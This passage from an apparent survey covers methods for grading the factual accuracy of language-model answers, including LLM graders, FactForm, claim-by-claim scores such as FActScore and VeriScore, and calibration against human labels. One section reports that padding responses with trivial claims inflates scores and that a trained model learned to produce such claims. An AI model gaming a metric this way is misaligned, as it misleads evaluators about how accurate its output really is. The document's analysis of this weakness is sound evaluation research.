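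Some reference-free graders make the opposite error, rejecting correct answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested a grader on HaluEval, a dataset that pairs correct answers with invented ones. The grader rejected 54 percent of the correct answers when given only the question and the response, and 20 percent when given the response alone. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the grader to form its own answer and reject anything different, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

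They then tested the grader on 500 pairs of answers with no help, with the source text that contained the answer, and with the reference. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with the source, and 0.919 with the reference. Part of the reference's advantage arises because the correct answers in this dataset repeat it. The share of invented answers that the grader caught is a fairer comparison, and it was only slightly higher with the reference (88.2 percent) than with the source (85.0 percent).

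### Reference, retrieved evidence or no help

Source text is less useful when it does not contain the whole answer. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested this in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* with 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. They computed every reference answer from a database of 45,441 experimental records, so the standard did not depend on human judgment. Some questions required a figure from one paper, and others required a median or a trend across many papers.

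Six systems, built on the same language model but with different ways of finding information, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4 percent were correct. Three graders judged each answer under three conditions: with the reference and its permitted tolerance, with the retrieved material, and with only the question and the answer. The retrieved material was up to eight passages and, for the system that queried the database, its queries and their results.

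| Grader | Help given | Kappa | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference | 0.98 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 20.1% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.58 | 33.2% | 8.9% | 20.8% |
| | None | 0.56 | 30.7% | 11.1% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference | 0.67 | 16.6% | 10.3% | 25.2% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.23 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 36.0% |
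| | None | 0.09 | 41.1% | 45.7% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reference | 0.62 | 7.3% | 17.0% | 32.5% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.25 | 44.5% | 25.6% | 31.7% |
| | None | 0.11 | 22.4% | 58.0% | 62.1% |

Claude's near-perfect result with the reference is not surprising, because it only had to compare two values under a stated rule. Retrieved passages barely helped it, because eight passages cannot confirm a median drawn from hundreds of papers. Even on questions about a single paper, it accepted 30 percent of the wrong answers with the passages and 35 percent without them. A paper may report many devices, and a passage about one device does not show whether the question is about that device.

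The accuracy Claude reported when grading with retrieved material, 20.8 percent, was close to the true 20.4 percent only because its errors happened to cancel out. It rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted a similar number of wrong ones.

The errors also changed which system looked best. Without help, both Qwen models gave the top rank to the system that answered from memory, which was right only 4.2 percent of the time. They accepted 67.9 and 91.3 percent of its wrong answers. Claude rated the system that queried the database as 66.4 percent accurate, when its true accuracy was 52.6 percent. It accepted 46.6 percent of that system's wrong answers, and 26.0 percent when it could read the queries and results. Trivia questions may be easier for an unaided grader, since it is more likely to know the answers.

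### Searching only when the grader is unsure

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lets a reference-free grader search the web only when its first verdict is too uncertain. The grader first gives a verdict without searching, and a program measures the uncertainty from the probabilities the grader assigned to the possible verdicts. If the uncertainty is low enough, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the program searches the web with the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and runs the grader again. If the uncertainty is still too high, the grader gives no verdict.

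Badshah and colleagues used responses with known labels to set the two limits on uncertainty. They chose the pair that let the grader judge the most responses while keeping an upper estimate of its error rate below a target. The table shows the share of responses that Qwen3-8B judged when the target was 20 percent. PopQA includes many questions about little-known subjects.

| Question set | Qwen3-8B's answers: memory only | With search | Llama 3.1 70B's answers: memory only | With search |
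|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 82% | 99% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 22% | 47% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 8% | 48% |
| HotpotQA (multi-hop) | 5% | 74% | 27% | 47% |

Search greatly increased the number of verdicts, but a 20 percent error target allows one in five to be wrong. With a 5 percent target, the same grader judged 12 to 17 percent of the TriviaQA responses and at most 1 percent of the others. Searching also made the grader less certain in 14 to 29 percent of cases. On multi-hop questions, one search may not find every fact the answer depends on.

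Search results also change over time. When Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches about three months later, the overlap between the old and new pages was 47 percent for TriviaQA and 40 percent for HotpotQA. The error rate stayed below its target, but anyone who wants to reproduce a verdict should save the pages it was based on.

Another language model labeled the responses in this study by comparing each one with the reference. If a correct response was missing from the reference list, its label was probably wrong. The study therefore shows how far search can replace a reference, but it doesn't test whether search can fill gaps in an incomplete one.

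### A reference that is only one of several correct answers

An incomplete reference can be worse than none if the grader treats it as complete. Kumar and colleagues found this with news summaries. A grader given the original article reached a balanced accuracy of 0.769. Adding a good summary written by a person lowered it to 0.618, and the grader rejected 70 percent of accurate sentences, up from 31 percent. Two good summaries can select different facts, and the grader probably rejected facts that the reference summary had left out.

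*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found a similar limit in small graders. With a reference, 11 of 14 models came within 4.4 percentage points of Claude Opus on JudgeBench, which tests whether a grader can pick the correct response from two. But on tasks about following precise instructions, which often have no single right answer, one small model was right 28 percent of the time with a reference and 50 percent with a checklist.

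Factual questions fall between these cases. Most have one correct answer, but some have several, as with Peking and Jicheng, and some references are out of date. A grader therefore needs to use the reference when it is enough to judge the answer, and other information when it is not.

### How FactForm grades a response

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, built a grader called FactForm to deal with incomplete references, after finding that gaps in references could distort the choice between methods of estimating a model's confidence. On 624 development responses, an LLM grader that relied only on the references wrongly accepted 5 responses and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. A match with the reference was good evidence that a response was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

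FactForm therefore trusts a match and looks for other evidence when there is none:

1. A language model reads the question and writes up to three Wikipedia searches.
2. A program collects about 4,000 characters of text from the results, preferring paragraphs that share words with the question and the searches.
3. The model turns this text into a note of at most six sentences. The note lists every acceptable answer it can find, or states that the text does not settle the question.
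4. The model receives the question, the references, the note and the response, and fills in a form with five fields in a fixed order.
5. A program converts the completed form into a score between 0 and 1.

The first three steps never use the response. If a search included the answer under test, it could turn up pages that mention that answer and miss the right one. Leaving the response out also allows the same note to be used for every system's response to a question, so every response is judged against the same evidence. However, a note written without the response may not cover an unusual but correct answer. Some bias can also remain, since the model may include its own guess at the answer in a search.

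The first field of the form records whether the response commits to one answer, several or none. The second compares that answer only with the references. If they do not match, the third records whether the note supports the answer, contradicts it or does not settle it. The fourth uses the model's own knowledge, but only when the answer differs from the references and the note does not settle it. The fifth records whether the response says anything false about what the question asks.

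The table shows the score for each path through the form. The last two columns show how often responses took each path in the main test and how often people judged those responses correct.

| Path | Score | Share of responses | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0 | 0.8% | 27% |
| Several answers without a choice | 0.25 | 2.1% | 69% |
| Same as a reference, or more specific and consistent | 1 | 55.3% | 98% |
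| No match, note supports the answer | 1 | 6.8% | 81% |
| No match, note contradicts it | 0 | 19.7% | 9% |
| Less specific than the references, note silent | 0.85 | 0.4% | 88% |
| Only part of a requested list, note silent | 0.6 | 0.6% | 67% |
| Different, note silent, model considers it correct | 0.75 | 2.2% | 95% |
| Different, note silent, model unsure | 0.5 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Different, note silent, model considers it incorrect | 0 | 11.1% | 10% |

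If the fifth field records a false statement, the program multiplies the score by 0.25, even when the answer matches a reference. The result is the form score *B*. The model also estimates *h*, the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the response, and the final score is:

*s* = 0.9*B* + 0.1*h*

The small share for *h* separates responses that took the same path. One question asks for the largest city in Ohio, and the references list only Cleveland, which Columbus has since overtaken. The response "Columbus" commits to one answer and matches no reference, but the note supports it, so *B* is 1. Because *h* is also close to 1, the final score rounds to 1.00. An LLM grader that had only the references scored the same response 0.

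### The test against eight other graders

Feng and colleagues fixed FactForm's prompts, its score table and the criteria for success before the main test. They then scored 998 new responses, one per question, from EVOUNA, a dataset of answers by five older systems to NQ-Open and TriviaQA questions. They chose 400 of these for human labelling: the 167 on which FactForm disagreed with at least one of three LLM graders, and 233 drawn at random from the rest. They weighted the results so that the labelled sample represented all 998.

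Two annotators saw only the question and the response, and looked up the facts themselves. A third settled the 44 disagreements. They judged 272 responses correct and 112 incorrect. The other 16 gave no answer or could not be judged.

Some graders give scores instead of verdicts, so the strict error here is the average amount by which correct responses score below 1, and the lenient error is the average score of incorrect responses. The balanced error is the mean of the two. The last column gives the chance that a correct response scores higher than an incorrect one, with ties counted as half.

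| Grader | Strict error | Lenient error | Balanced error | Correct ranked above incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 | 0.416 | 0.584 |
| Token F1 | 0.666 | 0.069 | 0.368 | 0.806 |
| Containment | 0.284 | 0.058 | 0.171 | 0.829 |
| BEM | 0.153 | 0.395 | 0.274 | 0.854 |
| PEDANTS | 0.164 | 0.318 | 0.241 | 0.850 |
| LLM, five-point scale | 0.161 | 0.071 | 0.116 | 0.930 |
| LLM, score from 0 to 1 | 0.169 | 0.062 | 0.116 | 0.921 |
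| LLM, correct or incorrect | 0.198 | 0.027 | 0.112 | 0.894 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.077 | 0.985 |

FactForm's balanced error was 0.035 lower than that of the next-best method, the binary LLM grader (95 percent interval 0.019 to 0.050). The gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct responses. FactForm was more lenient towards incorrect responses, with an error of 0.073 against the binary grader's 0.027.

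Which grader is better therefore depends on how often the system under test is correct. For a system that is right 60 percent of the time, these error rates would give an average score of about 58 percent with FactForm and 49 percent with the binary grader. But when fewer than about 28 percent of a system's responses are correct, the binary grader would have the lower total error, because there are fewer correct responses to wrongly reject.

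Both the note and the form contributed to the result. Without the note, FactForm's balanced error rose to 0.087. When the model had the same information and rules but gave only a probability, the error was 0.092. Adding the note to the three rival LLM graders lowered their errors from 0.112–0.116 to 0.095–0.097, closing about half the gap to FactForm. A team with a working LLM grader could try adding the note first, since it needs no new form or scoring program.

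The comparison also gave FactForm an advantage unrelated to retrieval. The prompts restricted the three rivals to the supplied evidence, whereas FactForm could fall back on the model's own knowledge. That may be why it beat them even without the note. The test did not include an ordinary LLM grader that had the references and could also use its own knowledge.

### How much the gaps in references matter

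The human labels also provided an estimate of how often EVOUNA's labels, which record agreement with the references, were factually wrong. About 30 percent of the responses labeled incorrect in EVOUNA were correct, and about 4 percent of those labeled correct were incorrect. Suppose a benchmark marks 60 of a system's 100 responses correct. At these rates, about 12 of the other 40 would be right and two or three of the 60 would be wrong, so the system's true accuracy would be nearly 70 percent instead of 60.

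These rates should not be used to correct scores on other benchmarks. Earlier audits found many outdated and damaged references in TriviaQA, and the rates also depend on the systems that gave the answers. A newer set with one carefully checked answer per question should have fewer gaps in its references.

FactForm's advantage came from responses that the references did not cover. On responses marked incorrect in EVOUNA, its balanced error was 0.156, compared with 0.316 to 0.346 for the three LLM graders. On responses marked correct, the binary grader had a lower error than FactForm, 0.192 compared with 0.244. It also had a lower error on an early part of the development data, 0.046 compared with 0.069. If the references are complete and current, comparing responses with them uses fewer resources and is probably more accurate.

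### Reasons for caution about FactForm

Feng and colleagues built the grader that performed best, wrote the prompts for the LLM graders they compared it with, and recruited the annotators from among their colleagues and acquaintances. They reduced the risk of bias by sealing all the scores before labelling began and hiding them from the annotators. The result doesn't depend on the exact values in the score table, since 729 alternative versions of the table gave balanced errors between 0.073 and 0.081.

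The annotators agreed less on responses where the graders disagreed (kappa 0.50) than on randomly chosen ones (0.85), so the labels are least certain on the responses that matter most for comparing the graders. If every dispute is settled in favour of the stricter annotator, FactForm has a balanced error of 0.101 and the binary grader 0.126. If every dispute is settled in favour of the more lenient annotator, the errors are 0.085 and 0.128. FactForm has the lower error in both cases, though its lead is smaller with the stricter labels.

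A more serious limit is that the main result used only one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the grader, FactForm no longer had the lowest error. On the 285 labelled responses that all four LLM-based graders scored, its balanced error was 0.071, compared with 0.050 to 0.051 for its rivals, though these differences could be due to chance. The rivals' prompts allowed the model to abstain, and Terra did so on 8 to 13 percent of all responses, so the 285 were probably easier than average. FactForm still ranked correct responses above incorrect ones more reliably than its rivals did. The two models' scores also differed more under FactForm than under the five-point or 0-to-1 graders, so anyone using FactForm to compare systems should use the same grading model throughout.

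Retrieval can also introduce errors. When FactForm accepted a response because the note supported it, people judged the response wrong 19 percent of the time. For a question about which number on the Beaufort scale equates to a gale, the reference is 8, but the response "9" scored 0.98 because the note loosely said that gales cover forces 8 and 9. FactForm can also interpret the form too literally. People accepted "New Zealand Cricket" as the team known as the Black Caps, but FactForm gave it 0.02 because the reference names the national cricket team.

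The notes come only from English Wikipedia as it stands on the day of the search. Wikipedia is a poor source for specialised subjects, and its current text can give the wrong answer to a question about an earlier date. For 212 of the 998 questions, the retrieved text did not determine the answer.

FactForm cost about $34 per 10,000 responses with two runs each, compared with $8 for an ordinary LLM grader that had the references. More than half of the responses matched a reference and did not need a note, so a developer could save money by writing notes only for questions where at least one response does not match a reference.

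## Grading long answers claim by claim

A short answer usually makes one assertion, so one verdict is enough, but a biography or an explanation makes dozens, some of which may be false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) studied biographies written by ChatGPT and found an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence. In 40 percent of the sentences, Wikipedia supported only some of the information. A grader that accepts only answers with no errors gives a zero both to a biography with two thirds of its facts right and to one with a tenth right. Adding a "partly correct" verdict helps little, because people disagree about what it should cover.

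The usual solution is to grade each claim separately and combine the results. Suppose that a system writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics. Her courage still inspires people today." A claim-by-claim grader works in six steps:

1. Split the response into claims. The second sentence contains two, that she won two Nobel Prizes and that both were in physics.
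2. Make each claim understandable alone. "She won two Nobel Prizes" becomes "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes", because a search for "she" would find nothing useful.
3. Drop what nobody can check. The last sentence is an opinion.
4. Find evidence for each remaining claim, on Wikipedia or the web.
5. Decide whether the evidence supports each claim. The claim that both prizes were in physics fails, because the second was in chemistry.
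6. Combine the verdicts. The evidence supports three of the four claims, or 75 percent.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore, which set the pattern for this approach in 2023, splits each response into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. A system's score is the share of atomic facts in each response that a chosen source supports, averaged over all responses except refusals. This assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose to grade biographies against Wikipedia because this roughly meets these conditions.

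Human graders first scored each of three systems' biographies of 183 people, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Where two graders labelled the same facts, they agreed on 88 to 96 percent of them. Min and colleagues then tried to reproduce the human scores automatically. The table shows some of the results as the percentage of facts supported.

| Grader | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
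| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT without evidence | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| LLaMA 7B with passages and a second check | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |

Without evidence, ChatGPT accepted far too many claims. When graders were given passages, the best automated score for each system was within 2 points of the human one, but no single grader did this for all three. The LLaMA grader was almost exact for two systems and 10 points too low for PerplexityAI. ChatGPT was better at judging individual facts, but the LLaMA grader came closer on two of the overall scores because the facts it wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected cancelled out. Someone without human labels would not know which grader to trust, so Min and colleagues recommend running both and reporting how well they agree.

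Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024. It replaced Wikipedia with Google Search so that it could grade answers on many topics. It also added steps to rewrite vague references and discard claims irrelevant to the question. In its developers' test, SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72 percent of about 16,000 facts. The developers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. But the facts came from FActScore's biographies, so the test did not cover the wider range of topics SAFE was built for.

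Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) make this criticism in *VERISCORE* and add that both earlier methods try to check everything, including opinions and hypothetical examples. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. A model reads each sentence with its neighbours so it can replace pronouns as it extracts the claims. Each claim is then used as a search query, and a second model compares the claim with up to ten results.

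Three people compared the lists of claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts, and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. However, the test's design favoured VeriScore, because the raters had to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, and Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money.

In a second test, people compared 320 claims with the search results. They found 55 percent supported and less than 3 percent contradicted, and could not decide on the rest. VeriScore labels both contradicted and undecided claims "unsupported." The label therefore usually means that the search results neither confirmed nor contradicted the claim, which is weaker evidence of an error than a contradiction.

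### Precision and F1-at-K

The percentage in the Curie example is the response's precision, the share of its claims that are supported. Precision doesn't measure what a response leaves out or how much it tells the reader. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she became queen. Two small models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, had a precision of about 40 percent, but Vicuna made 46 claims per biography and Alpaca made 17.

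SAFE's developers therefore added recall. Since nobody has a list of everything a good long answer should contain, they compare the number of supported claims with a chosen target, *K*. With *S* supported and *U* unsupported claims, the formulas are:

precision = *S* / (*S* + *U*)

recall = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is greater than *K*

Like token F1, F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A response with no supported claims scores 0. If a response has 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims, its precision is 40/50, or 0.80. With *K* = 64, its recall is 40/64, or 0.625, and its F1@K is 0.70. The table shows how this response's score changes with *K*.

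| *K* | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.70 |
| 178 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Published scores also vary with *K*. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 percent with *K* = 64 and 66.4 percent with *K* = 178.

For each kind of question, Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims per response across all the tested models, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot requests. Adding a few models that make many claims per response can therefore raise *K* and lower the other models' scores. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, instead describes *K* as the median number of supported claims, which is usually lower. Two VeriScore results are comparable only if they use the same *K*, the same models to extract and check claims, and the same source of evidence.

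F1@K can also penalise short responses. One version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 9 sentences per response and averaged 43.5 percent, while another wrote 16 and averaged 56.0 percent. Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to shorter responses but concede that longer ones are not always better.

Graders need a separate rule for responses that contain no claims. FActScore leaves refusals out of the average, while *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) gives every response without claims a precision of zero. Excluding these responses raised the precision of FAITH, a method for making models more factual, from 0.101 to 0.781 on one set of prompts.

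### How errors arise at each step

Language models rarely misrepresent a response when they split it into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand. Only one misrepresented the original response, and 13 were hard to understand without the surrounding text.

Deciding how finely to split a response is harder. Song and colleagues found that SAFE produced four claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If only the last is unsupported, the response gets 75 percent for what is really one assertion. Other sentences lose some of their meaning when split. One response stated that a karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A grader can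 confirm both the victory and the reputation without confirming that the victory strengthened the reputation.

Filters can remove too much or too little. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's relevance check removed claims that should have counted. VeriScore's filter keeps some text that it should drop. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports that two of its authors reviewed 300 of VeriScore's claims and agreed that 24 were not claims.

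Search causes many of the remaining errors. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes how SAFE concluded from repetitive and misleading snippets that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations, when it had four. In *R2VC*, Dixit and Pandey (2026) classified 250 errors made by their own fact-checking system. Retrieval failures were the largest group, most often because the system had found a page about the wrong person or thing. The system was also most overconfident in these cases, so a person who reviewed only low-confidence verdicts would miss many of them.

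The choice of source affects the score even when the search works. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* checked claims from biographies first against web results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia as the source, precision fell by about 20 points for methods that produce long responses, and their ranking changed. Many true details about a person are not in their Wikipedia article.

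In the same study, among claims on which the two annotators agreed, VeriScore's final verdicts were correct for about 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. If these rates applied to the response with 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims, about one of the 40 would be false and three or four of the 10 would be true. The response's true precision would then be about 0.85 instead of the measured 0.80. For a response with a measured precision of 0.50, the true precision would be 0.66. VeriScore would therefore exaggerate the gap between a good response and a poor one, although the error rates probably differ between systems.

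### Padding a response with easy claims

Because every claim counts equally, a system can raise its score by adding claims that are trivially true. Suppose we add 24 sentences such as "Warsaw is a city in Poland" to the same response. It now has 64 supported claims and the same 10 unsupported ones. Precision rises to 0.86, recall to 1, and F1@K from 0.70 to 0.93, even though the response is more tedious to read.

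*Core* (2024) identifies two forms of padding, obvious facts and repetition, and proposes counting only informative claims that don't repeat one another. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, methods that write long responses lost 4 to 7 points of precision on biographies, and 11 to 15 points on a more varied set of prompts, when irrelevant claims were removed. The risk is greatest when developers train a model to maximise the score. In the same study, one training method rewarded irrelevant and repeated claims, and the model learned to produce them.

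A developer can remove duplicate and irrelevant claims before scoring, but this may also remove useful ones. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the average number of facts and the share of refusals alongside precision, which makes padding and excessive caution easier to notice.

### When splitting is worth the cost

Checking every claim is expensive. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 to grade 400 GPT-4o responses with commercial models, or about $2.60 each, and then trained smaller open models to do the same work. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains one model to extract and check all the claims in roughly a single pass. FaStFact, as summarised in *ElementCheck* (2026), does not search for evidence on claims the model is already confident about. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims and stores the evidence it finds, so one search can serve several claims. This saves money, but a page about the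 wrong person could cause errors across the whole group.

*EAVer* also measures mistakes in splitting answers into claims separately from mistakes in the verdicts. Its false support rate, the lenient error rate for claims, is the share of unsupported claims that the grader marks as supported. Anyone testing a claim-by-claim grader should measure both kinds of mistake, because a correct verdict on a badly split claim is of little use.

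Splitting an answer into claims shows which statements are wrong, lets the grader give credit for the rest, and produces short claims that are easier to search for. But each step adds its own errors, and the connections between claims can be lost. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested splitting on real-world claims with hand-annotated evidence. Splitting improved the verdicts when each part had its own evidence and reliable labels. It made no difference or made the verdicts worse when the evidence was less specific or the labels were unreliable.

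The best size for a claim also depends on the model that checks it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trains the splitting model to produce claims that suit the checking model. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), this raised fact-checking scores by up to 6.24 points on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each type of verdict equal weight.

Splitting an answer into claims works better for biographies and other texts made up of separate facts than for explanations and arguments. Song and colleagues found that claims averaged 7 words in biographies and 12 in answers to requests for simple explanations. The longer claims were often about causes or trends that no single search result could confirm. For example, the grader VeriScore rejected a claim that Japanese people had encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, because no search result mentioned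 both the tigers and the era.

### Matching the items in a list

If the answer is a list and a reference answer exists, the grader doesn't need to extract claims or search for evidence. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 9,045 questions whose answers have 3 to 10 items. One question asks which Bruno Mars songs were nominated for a choreography award in years when he was both performer and choreographer. The reference answer is "The Lazy Song", "Treasure" and "Finesse (Remix)".

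A program splits the response and the reference into items, then pairs them one to one so that the pairs share the most words overall. An LLM grader judges each pair, and any extra item in the response counts as incorrect. Suppose the reference lists three songs and a system answers "Finesse", "Treasure", "Grenade" and "Just the Way You Are". If the grader accepts the first two, precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.57. Recall is more informative here than in F1@K because the reference shows exactly which items are missing.

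Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that the grader agreed with people on 92.8 percent of 3,313 items from 571 responses, with a kappa of 0.79. A simple cutoff on word overlap agreed with people on 89.3 percent. The pairing step was right 99.7 percent of the time. The grader was slightly stricter than people, giving GPT-5.4 an F1 of 32.8 percent compared with their 34.9 percent. A much smaller grading model gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.6 percent with a 120-billion-parameter grader and 35.4 percent with a 4-billion-parameter one.

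In the same study, judging the whole list at once agreed poorly with human judgments, which supports grading item by item. But a program can't separate the items if the response doesn't follow the required format, so the score partly measures formatting. Each reference also comes from a single Wikipedia table, so a correct item missing from the table counts as an error.

### Grading with an expert's rubric

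For answers that are not simple lists, an expert can write a rubric that describes what a good response must contain and how to score it. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of using rubrics with LLM graders. The simplest gives the model the whole rubric in one call. Another makes a separate call for each required item and adds up the results. The other three use a model or an optimisation program to rewrite the rubric or the prompt.

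One of the study's four tasks, a set of 48 biology responses, was the closest to factual question answering. The rubrics had 1 to 22 items, and three doctoral-level biologists scored the responses. The table shows how far each grader's scores were from the experts' scores on average, as a percentage of the scale.

| Grader | Whole rubric | One item at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 14.4 |
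| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 14.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 | 15.5 |

The larger models did slightly better with the whole rubric and the smaller ones with separate items. With only 48 responses, most of these differences could be due to chance, although Claude 3.5 Haiku's is large. The study also tried breaking rubrics into weighted sub-criteria on other tasks, which often made grading worse. On a test of harmful responses, it raised GPT-4.1's error from 9.8 to 23.5 percent.

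The study's headline result, a 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in error with the single rubric, reflects the choice of model, because it compares newer models with weaker ones that also used a single rubric. The evidence for the simpler method comes from comparing methods on the same model, as in the table. Dev and colleagues tested mostly OpenAI models and no reasoning models, so a developer with a newer grader should repeat the comparison.

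These results are consistent with the case for checking claims separately. With a rubric, an expert has already decided which facts matter, and the grader only has to look for them. Padding also earns no credit unless the rubric rewards length. But a grader using a rubric that lists only required facts will miss false statements about anything else, so a claim-by-claim check may still be useful alongside it.

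### LFQA-E and the limits of automatic measures

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automatic measures can identify the better of two long answers. The benchmark has 7,323 pairs of responses to 1,618 questions in English and Chinese, and experts reviewed the reference for each question. Annotators decided which response was more accurate and complete according to the reference, or declared a tie. The table shows how often several measures, and a separate group of people with doctorates, matched the annotators' choices.

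| Measure | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| People | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% |
| o1-mini | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% |
| BERTScore | 53.3% |
| ROUGE | 52.6% |
| Response length | 47.7% |

No measure came close to matching people. Ties were the hardest cases because the models almost always picked a winner. GPT-4o recognised the most ties, but only 9.2 percent of them in English and 14.6 percent in Chinese. The measures also disagreed with one another, and on the English pairs, kappa between any two of the six compared was at most 0.43.

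Fan and colleagues chose responses of similar quality, so these figures understate how well the measures separate a good answer from a poor one. The labels are also uncertain, with a kappa of about 0.65 between annotators. Even so, a grader that cannot detect a tie will report differences between systems that people would not see.

Fan and colleagues read the explanations from DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini and found two main faults. The models failed to identify the key points in a response, or failed to penalise irrelevant and incorrect details. The human annotators avoided both faults by extracting the key information from the reference and checking each response for it, piece by piece. The published comparison includes no grader that works this way, so it is unclear how much of the gap claim-by-claim grading would close.

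## Testing a grader against human labels

The usual procedure for testing a grader against human labels has five steps:

1. Choose questions of the kind the grader will face, and remove any with a faulty reference answer.
2. Collect responses from several systems, both strong and weak, so that the sample contains more than one style of writing and enough incorrect responses.
3. Have two people label each response separately, without knowing which system wrote it, what the grader decided or what the other person decided.
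4. Ask a third person to settle the disagreements.
5. Run the grader on the same responses and count the strict and lenient errors.

The result is a calibration set, a sample of responses with both human labels and grader verdicts.

In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) labelled 2,598 responses to multi-hop questions in this way. Two people first screened 1,300 questions, and 866 passed. Six others then labelled the responses, with two people labelling each one. No labeller saw more than one system's response to the same question, so one response could not influence how they judged another. A separate adjudicator settled disagreements.

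Labellers also need practice. For *Judge's Verdict*, a comparison of 54 grading models, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) gave their labellers worked examples and a pilot of 350 tasks, and required 80 percent accuracy before the main labelling began. If labellers agree almost completely, one label per response may be enough. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had three people label a sample of 1,200 answers to TriviaQA questions, found very few disagreements, and used one person per answer after that.

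### What the common question sets test

Most tests of graders draw on a few public question sets, and each one is hard to grade for a different reason.

| Set | Type | Questions | Main difficulty for a grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Open-domain | Queries that people typed into a search engine | Vague wording, and answers that change over time |
| TriviaQA | Open-domain | Questions from 14 quiz websites | Aliases, and reference lists with errors |
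| AmbigQA | Open-domain | Search queries, many with more than one reading | Several correct answers that differ in substance |
| HotpotQA | Multi-hop | Questions written from pairs of Wikipedia articles | A guess can match a yes-or-no reference |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Multi-hop | Chains and comparisons, such as which of two films has the director who was born first | A guess between two names is right half the time |
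| MuSiQue | Multi-hop | Two to four linked single-fact questions | Ambiguity at any step can change the final answer |

A grader's good result on one dataset is weak evidence that it will do well on another. TriviaQA answers are mostly names, so a grader that does well there may still fail on the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA.

The multi-hop sets need the most screening. Chu and colleagues kept a question only if it was clear and the supplied passages supported the reference answer and no other. They kept 93 percent of their questions from 2WikiMultihopQA and 83 percent of those from HotpotQA, but only 42.5 percent of the 600 from MuSiQue. Of the 434 questions they rejected across the three sets, 155 were ambiguous and 34 had a reference that did not match the evidence, faults that would spoil a test of any grader. For another 230, the passages lacked a necessary fact or link, which matters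 less if the labellers only compare responses with the reference.

### EVOUNA and the first LLM graders

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, built the EVOUNA dataset to test text comparison and LLM graders against human labels. They took 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and 2,000 from TriviaQA, and removed those whose answers change or whose references were badly damaged. Five systems answered the remaining 4,958 questions, and the researchers labelled all of the nearly 25,000 responses themselves.

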